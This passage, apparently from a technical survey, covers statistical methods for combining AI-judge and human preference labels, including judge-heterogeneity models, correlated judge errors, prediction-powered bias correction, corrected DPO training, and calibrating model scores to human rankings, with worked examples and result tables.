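| Each generalist's adjustment | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each generalist's total score | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert puts A ahead of B by 0.5 and picks A 62.2% of the time. The two generalists each put B ahead by 1.75 and pick A 14.8% of the time. The pooled chance that A wins is (0.622 + 0.148 + 0.148)/3 = 0.306, so a pooled model ranks B first.

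A model that describes judges only by their sensitivities also ranks B first. With unlimited answers, it estimates the expert's sensitivity at about 0.7 times the generalists', so the only judge who understands the code appears to be the least reliable.

HJA describes all three judges correctly, but its consensus still ranks B first. Nothing in the fit shows that the dissenting judge is the expert, since the expert's γ_k is 1, like the other judges'. Someone who knows which judge can read code can use that judge's ranking, which pooling would have hidden.

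### What HJA adds on real data

Yu and colleagues compared HJA with the sensitivity-only and pooled models on Chatbot Arena, two other public datasets and the data from 18 judges. They fitted the models to 80% of the comparisons in each dataset and predicted the rest. The last three columns cover the pairs whose overall win rates were closest to 50%.

| Dataset | All pairs, pooled | All pairs, sensitivity only | All pairs, HJA | Closest pairs, pooled | Closest pairs, sensitivity only | Closest pairs, HJA |
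|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% | 57% | 58% | 68% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% | 55% | 55% | 69% |
| 18-judge data | 61% | 61% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 60% |

The sensitivities barely improved prediction because this test measures only whether a model predicts the right winner, and a model with positive sensitivities predicts the same winner of a pair for every judge. HJA can predict different winners for different judges.

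Its results on the closest pairs suggest that many apparent ties were disagreements between judges. If every judge had been undecided, no model could have predicted much more than half of the verdicts. An accuracy of 68% to 74% on the public datasets means that the judges had fairly stable preferences that cancelled out when their verdicts were combined.

But these figures measure how well HJA predicts the judges' verdicts, and predicting a biased judge more accurately doesn't make the ranking more correct. Yu and colleagues did not compare these rankings with human preferences.

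They also tested how stable the rankings were after adding noisy judges. With ten such judges added to Chatbot Arena, 82% of the models kept their exact rank under HJA, 46% under the sensitivity-only model and 21% under pooling. On the 18-judge data, the figures were 33%, 36% and 12%.

HJA was much less robust to a judge with a consistent bias. In another test, the researchers added one judge that always favoured the lowest-ranked third of the models and made about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's rankings before and after adding this judge.

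| Dataset | Pooled | Sensitivity only | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.62 |
| 18-judge data | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

HJA performed best on the three public datasets, but it did well only on UltraFeedback, and no method did well on the fourth dataset. The sensitivity-only fits stopped before converging, so their column may understate that method's performance. One likely reason for HJA's poor results is that its consensus averages the judges' scores, and a perfectly consistent judge gets extreme scores. If nine judges put A ahead of B by 1 and a tenth puts B ahead by 12, the average puts B ahead by 0.3.

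A real judge caused a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, GLM-4.5-Air had the highest sensitivity to the consensus but also an unusually large disagreement with it. When Yu and colleagues removed it from MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, the judge Llama-4-Scout, which had looked like noise, appeared moderately sensitive. Part of this change occurs because sensitivities must average 1, so removing a very high one raises the others.

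Xu and colleagues had estimated a sensitivity of almost zero for GLM-4.5-Air on the 18-judge data and left it out of their intervals because including the judge made the calculation unstable. The two findings may both be right, since the datasets differ, but they are a good reason to look at a judge's verdicts before trusting its estimated sensitivity.

### When most judges share a bias

All of these models rate judges as more reliable when they fit a common pattern, but that pattern can be a shared mistake. Suppose five judges compare four answers equally often. Three like long answers and care somewhat about quality, while the other two care only about quality. Their scores are as follows.

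| Answer | Each of three judges who like length | Each of two judges who want quality |
|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 3 | 2 |
| Good and short | 1 | 2 |
| Bad and long | 2 | 0 |
| Bad and short | 0 | 0 |

The good short answer gets 51% of the votes against the bad long one, and pooled Bradley–Terry puts it ahead by 0.18. A sensitivity model gives the two quality judges about half the sensitivity of the others. This is enough to put the bad long answer ahead, so estimating reliability has made the ranking worse.

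Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside information, no method can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. HJA would at least show the two camps, and its consensus would put the good short answer ahead by 0.2. With only one quality judge out of five, it would put the bad long answer ahead by 0.4. If all five judges favored length equally, HJA would include that preference in the consensus, because its disagreement term covers only differences between judges.

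Judges often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly judges' errors on the same questions are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is about as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula.

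| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of the shared mistakes came from wrongly choosing the label "contradiction".

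The three commercial models in the table were each right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly below the judges' average of 71%.

Judges from different companies may still make correlated errors. In SynthAVE, errors were less correlated between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors on RewardBench as Google's Gemini models did with each other. Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the correlation, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate on RewardBench than that of the three commercial models. A panel can still be useful, since SynthAVE's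 panel outperformed each of its members.

Shared errors also make the confidence intervals too narrow, because the formula treats answers as independent once the scores and sensitivities are known. If ten judges with an error correlation of 0.21 answer the same questions, the true variance is about 2.9 times what the formula gives, so the intervals should be 1.7 times as wide. Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent turned a non-significant difference into a significant one in up to 28% of their comparisons.

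An analyst can correct for this by treating each question, not each vote, as one observation. That widens the intervals but doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't help if the judges all favour long answers. AGORA, which Ahn released in December 2026, also assumes that judges' ratings are independent once an item's quality is known. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted labels, which can expose mistakes that the whole panel makes.

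## Combining human and AI preference labels

A small set of human labels can reveal and correct an AI judge's errors. AI labels are cheap and consistent, but their errors may all be in the same direction, as when a judge favours long answers. Human labels are expensive and noisy, but their average approaches the right value as more are collected, provided the raters resemble the people whose preferences matter.

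Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer chatbot A's answers to chatbot B's, and the true share is 60%. An AI judge picks A on 90% of the pairs where a person would pick A and on 30% of the pairs where a person would pick B. It therefore picks A on 66% of all pairs, which is 6 percentage points too high, even though it agrees with people on 82% of them. The developer has human labels on 100 pairs and runs the judge on those pairs and 10,000 more. The full correction takes the judge's share for A on the 10,000 pairs and subtracts the difference between the judge's share and the human share on the 100.

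The table gives each estimate's error in percentage points. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

| Estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Human labels with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels | 0 | 4.9 | 24.0 | 100 |
| 10,000 AI labels | 6.0 | 0.5 | 36.2 | 66 |
| Both pooled | 5.9 | 0.5 | 35.5 | 68 |
| Full correction | 0 | 4.2 | 17.9 | 134 |
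| Best partial correction | 0 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 162 |

The 10,000 AI labels give an estimate about as accurate as 66 human labels would, and a million would hardly improve it, because nearly all of the error is bias. Pooling the human and AI labels barely reduces the error, since human labels make up only 1% of the total. The corrected estimate removes the bias and is also less noisy than one from the human labels alone. If the 100 human-labeled pairs happen to contain unusually many good answers from A, the shares of human and AI labels favoring A both rise on those pairs, and much of the fluctuation cancels when one share is subtracted from the other.

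### Humans and judges in one rater model

An analyst could instead fit one of the earlier rater models to all the labels, estimating an accuracy η_k or a sensitivity γ_k for each person and each AI judge. But these parameters measure agreement with the fitted ranking, as Xu and colleagues stress for γ_k, and an AI judge that supplies 99% of the labels largely determines that ranking.

Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 73% of the time, the AI judge prefers the long one 73% of the time, and there are again 100 human and 10,000 AI labels. With its usual initialization, Crowd-BT ranks the long answer higher and estimates the judge's accuracy as 1 and the people's as 0.

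Human anchors prevent this. If the analyst fixes the people's accuracy at 1, or at a value measured on gold pairs, the best fit puts the short answer ahead and gives the judge an accuracy of 0. (The fitting procedure should start from the human labels, or it may stop at the other solution.)

Anchors determine which direction counts as accurate, but they don't remove a bias that affects only some pairs. A judge that agrees with people about everything except length will have high accuracy on most pairs, so its 10,000 labels will outweigh the human labels whenever a long and a short answer are close in quality. The model needs a separate term for that bias, like the one in FactorBT.

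Another option is to estimate the judge's two error rates separately. In the first example, they turn the judge's 66% back into the true share:

(0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimation and lets them vary between kinds of output. But the result depends heavily on these rates. If the developer knew each rate only to within 5 percentage points, the true share could be anywhere from 52% to 68%.

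### Subtracting the judge's bias

The correction in the first example is a case of prediction-powered inference, which needs no model of why the judge makes mistakes. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to Bradley–Terry scores. People and the judge both label n pairs, and the judge alone labels N more. If h_i is the human label on pair i, a_i is the judge's label, and ℓ_s is the usual Bradley–Terry loss under the scores s, the estimated scores minimize

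(1/n) Σ_i [ℓ_s(h_i) − λ ℓ_s(a_i)] + (λ/N) Σ_j ℓ_s(a_j)

The first sum runs over the n pairs with both labels, and the second over the other N pairs. If both sets of pairs come from the same source, the two judge terms cancel on average, which leaves the loss on human labels. With two chatbots, the estimated gap is the log-odds of the corrected win share. This estimate averages about 0.41 in the example, while the judge's labels alone give 0.66.

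The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judge's labels count. For a win rate, the best value is

λ = Cov(h, a) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(a)]

which is 0.64 in the example. If the judge's labels are unrelated to people's, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only human labels. Always using λ = 1 can backfire. When Boyeau and colleagues ranked models that predict the effects of protein mutations, the full correction did worse than the laboratory measurements alone, while tuning λ was worth about 50% more measurements.

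Small samples can also produce impossible values. If people pick A on 95% of the doubly labelled pairs, and the judge picks A on 80% of those pairs and 90% of the rest, the full correction adds the 15-point difference to the 90%. This gives A a win rate of 105%, which no finite gap between A and its opponent can fit.

Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on 16,000 human votes about 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. They hid most of the votes and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. The correction had the same effect as adding 20% to 25% more human labels, so 200 labels with it were as informative as about 245 without it. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%. The corrected rankings also correlated better with the ranking from all the votes.

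In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) applied the same correction to win rates and gave each chatbot a range of possible ranks. With enough data, every range contains the chatbot's true rank at the same time with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Because all the ranges must be correct at once, the method places one of 12 chatbots above another only if their win rates differ by at least 4.6 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single comparison. With 990 human labels and no AI judge, that is roughly 25 percentage points.

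Chatzi and colleagues compared ranges of plausible ranks for 12 chatbots with the ranges based on 6,336 human labels. GPT-4's verdicts alone gave narrow ranges that were often wrong. For 7 of the 12 chatbots, including the top two, the most frequent rank differed from the one based on the large human sample. Correcting GPT-4's verdicts with 990 human labels reduced the number of mismatches to 3. Corrected verdicts from either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus balanced narrowness and correctness better than the 990 human labels alone, but corrected verdicts from GPT-3.5 did not.

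The correction requires human labels on a random sample of the pairs, or on a non-random sample that the analyst reweights. It also treats human labels as the target, so if careless raters pull every human share toward 50%, the corrected share moves toward 50% too.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The gains in these tests are modest, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that they often have to be. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, even an unlimited number of AI labels can't make the human labels worth more than

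1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. In the first example, ρ² is 0.385 and the limit is 1.63. Their main theorem is that this factor is at most 2 when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. It assumes that:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, or wins or loses.
- People label a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

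Suppose a model fails on 2% of questions and a judge is wrong on 2%. At best, the judge flags every real failure and raises an equal number of false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. The resulting correlation gives a factor of 1.96.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any savings. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random, the judge's labels match the correct ones 82% of the time, the same rate as for the judge in the first example. This judge also has no bias, but its labels contain no information about which answers are right.

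When the evaluated model competes with other chatbots, the last assumption holds only if the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the model's win rate. Agreement is often higher, as in the example, where it is 82% and the win rate is 60%. The limit based on ρ still applies. For an unbiased judge and a model that wins half its comparisons, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the judge's agreement with people, so the savings exceed a factor of two only when agreement is above 85%. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, where judges agreed with experts about 85% of the time, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never exceeded it.

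Disagreement among people also limits how many human labels an AI judge can save. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair were equally close, a judge that always picked the more popular summary would therefore match a single rater's label only 83% of the time. At an even win rate, this ideal judge would increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1.79, so it would save at most 44% of the human labels otherwise needed.

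A judge can save more if judging is much easier than the task. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge with half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can raise the factor to four. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

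The limit also doesn't count human labels collected for other models. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses such labels to evaluate a new chatbot before people have compared it with others. It measures how far the judge's win rates or Bradley–Terry scores for earlier chatbots were from the human ones, and assumes that the new chatbot is like another draw from the same population as the earlier ones. Under that assumption, the judge's error on the new chatbot has a 90% chance of falling within the range of its errors on 19 earlier ones. The assumption would fail if, for instance, the new chatbot was the first to write in a style that the judge rates much higher than people do.

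### Training on corrected labels

The same subtraction works on a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues proposed a corrected version of DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). It takes the average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts

(1/n) Σ_i w_i [ℓ(a_i) − ℓ(h_i)]

over the pairs with both labels. The weight w_i is needed because human-labelled pairs often come from older datasets, written by different models. It is the probability of the pair's two responses under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. If each response is ten times as likely under the first model, the pair counts 100 times, so a few pairs can dominate the correction.

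Xia and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the loss in reward. Under the stronger of two sets of conditions, the part of the bound that comes from having few human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving ν therefore shrinks this part as much as doubling n.

The experiments covered film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using judges deliberately biased toward the first answer, longer answers or their own style. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. When 20% of pairs had target labels, the corrected methods beat simple mixing and came close to training on clean labels alone. The target labels came from a sentiment model for the reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks, rather than from people, so the experiments show that the method can correct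 one model toward another.

In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues trained two image generators, SD1.5 and SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images from each of two datasets. People had labelled a quarter of the pairs, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL labelled the rest. The table gives the trained generators' average PickScore, a model's prediction of how much people will like an image.

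| Training labels | Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | HPDv2, SD1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

The correction helped much more on Pick-a-Pic, where the judge agreed with people 83% of the time, than on HPDv2, where it agreed 93% of the time and left less bias to remove. On Pick-a-Pic, the correction worked about as well as using four times as many human labels. This result is compatible with the limit of Dorner and colleagues, which concerns estimating a win rate, and PickScore may level off while more human labels would still add information.

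About 20 people also compared the generated images without knowing which method had produced them. With ties excluded, they preferred the corrected generator to the one trained on mixed labels in 54.1% of comparisons overall (95% interval 50.4% to 57.7%) and in 57.3% on visual quality. They preferred the generator trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one in 54.0% of comparisons. By this measure, the correction recovered only part of the benefit of the extra human labels.

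The corrected loss can be unstable. Pham and colleagues show that it is equivalent to exaggerating the human corrections and keeping the AI labels on all other pairs. When half of each training batch has human labels, as in their experiments, a pair that the judge labelled 0 and a person labelled 1 gets a target of 2, and a pair with the opposite labels gets a target of −1. As with the robust loss for flipped labels, a flexible network could keep lowering its loss on such a pair forever. Their short training runs probably limited this problem.

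Their method also has no λ to reduce the weight of a poor judge's labels. When they flipped AI labels at random until half were wrong, the corrected SD1.5 generator scored 21.65 on Pick-a-Pic, better than the 21.56 from mixing but worse than the 21.76 from the 1,250 human labels alone.

The correction will be too small if the judge was trained on the same human labels that the correction uses, because the judge will agree with those labels more often than with new ones. In the SD1.5 test, the correction raised PickScore by 0.20 with an outside judge and by only 0.05 when the generator labelled its own training pairs.

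### Choosing which pairs people label

A developer can use routing, which sends people the pairs that the judge is most likely to get wrong instead of a random sample. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of the pairs are hard. If the developer can recognize the hard pairs and sends them all to people, the judge's remaining labels disagree with people on 4% of all pairs. If the developer sends people a random fifth instead, the figure is 9.6%.

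But routing can leave a bias. If all the disagreements on easy pairs favour the same chatbot, its win rate will still be 4 points too high, and this can't be detected from the human labels on hard pairs. A safer design gives every pair some chance of human labelling, makes that chance higher for hard pairs, and weights each human correction by the inverse of that pair's chance. If the judge's errors favour neither chatbot, the best split in this example gives 41% of the human labels to the hard fifth of pairs. This is as good as spreading 29% more labels evenly across all pairs.

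In the reward-model project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators helped verify fewer than 500,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. An automatic process then curated tens of millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model with 70 billion parameters.

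The project attributes most of the improvement to human effort, but it also reports that the largest gains came in the automatic stage. The results show that selecting pairs carefully matters more than adding more of them, but not how much worse the reward model would have been if AI judges had done the verification too.

### Order from people, scale from a model

Aggregate-then-Calibrate, the method of Xie and colleagues, takes the order of the items from people and the distances between them from a predictive model. The first stage fits the sensitivity model to human comparisons and keeps only the ranking. The second stage uses isotonic regression to adjust the predictive model's scores so that no item scores below one ranked beneath it, with the smallest possible sum of squared changes. The algorithm averages neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order until all the scores fit the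 ranking.

In this example, the human ranking from lowest to highest is A, B, C, D, E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Model's score | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| After averaging B and C | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| After averaging B, C and D | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The total squared error falls from 32 to 8. But if the model's scores had been exactly right and people had wrongly swapped B and D, the same averaging would have raised the error from 0 to 8. Averaging also leaves the total of the scores unchanged, so the method can't correct a model that scores everything 3 points too high.

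Xie and colleagues proved that if the human ranking is entirely correct and the model's scores contradict it, moving the scores to the nearest set that satisfies the ranking always brings them closer to the true scores. This works because the true scores also satisfy the ranking. An entirely correct ranking is unrealistic with hundreds of items, but they also give an error bound for imperfect rankings, which grows with the expected number of pairs in the wrong order.

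The method was tested on the reading-difficulty data, using a predictive model trained on some of the true difficulty levels with noise added. The table compares the human scores, the model's scores and the adjusted scores for three ways of producing the human ranking.

| Human ranking from | Rank correlation: human, model, adjusted | Mean squared error: human, model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity model | 0.375, 0.399, 0.410 | 8.66, 29.00, 8.12 |
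| Crowd-BT | 0.354, 0.399, 0.399 | 8.30, 29.00, 7.56 |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 0.340, 0.399, 0.373 | 7.76, 29.00, 8.10 |

The adjustment greatly reduced the model's squared error, but the model was easy to improve on. If the 12 difficulty levels were equally common, guessing the average level for every text would give a squared error of only 11.9. The effect on the ranking was small and depended on the first stage. When that stage was pooled Bradley–Terry, the adjusted scores ranked the texts worse than the model had, and their squared error was higher than that of the human scores.

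In the second test, 300 people made 8,700 comparisons between pairs of 30 images, judging which contained more dots. Simple image-processing software counted the dots in damaged copies of the images. Adjusting the software's counts to the sensitivity model's ranking reduced their squared error from 11.75 to 9.61 and raised the rank correlation from 0.923 to 0.940, putting about four more of the 435 pairs in the right order. At every level of damage, adjusting the counts to an order based on people's numerical estimates worked less well than using their rankings.

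People had an advantage in this test because they saw the undamaged images. When people and an AI judge read the same two chatbot answers, neither has extra information, so the benefit of the human ranking depends on whether people's judgments are closer to the target than the AI's.
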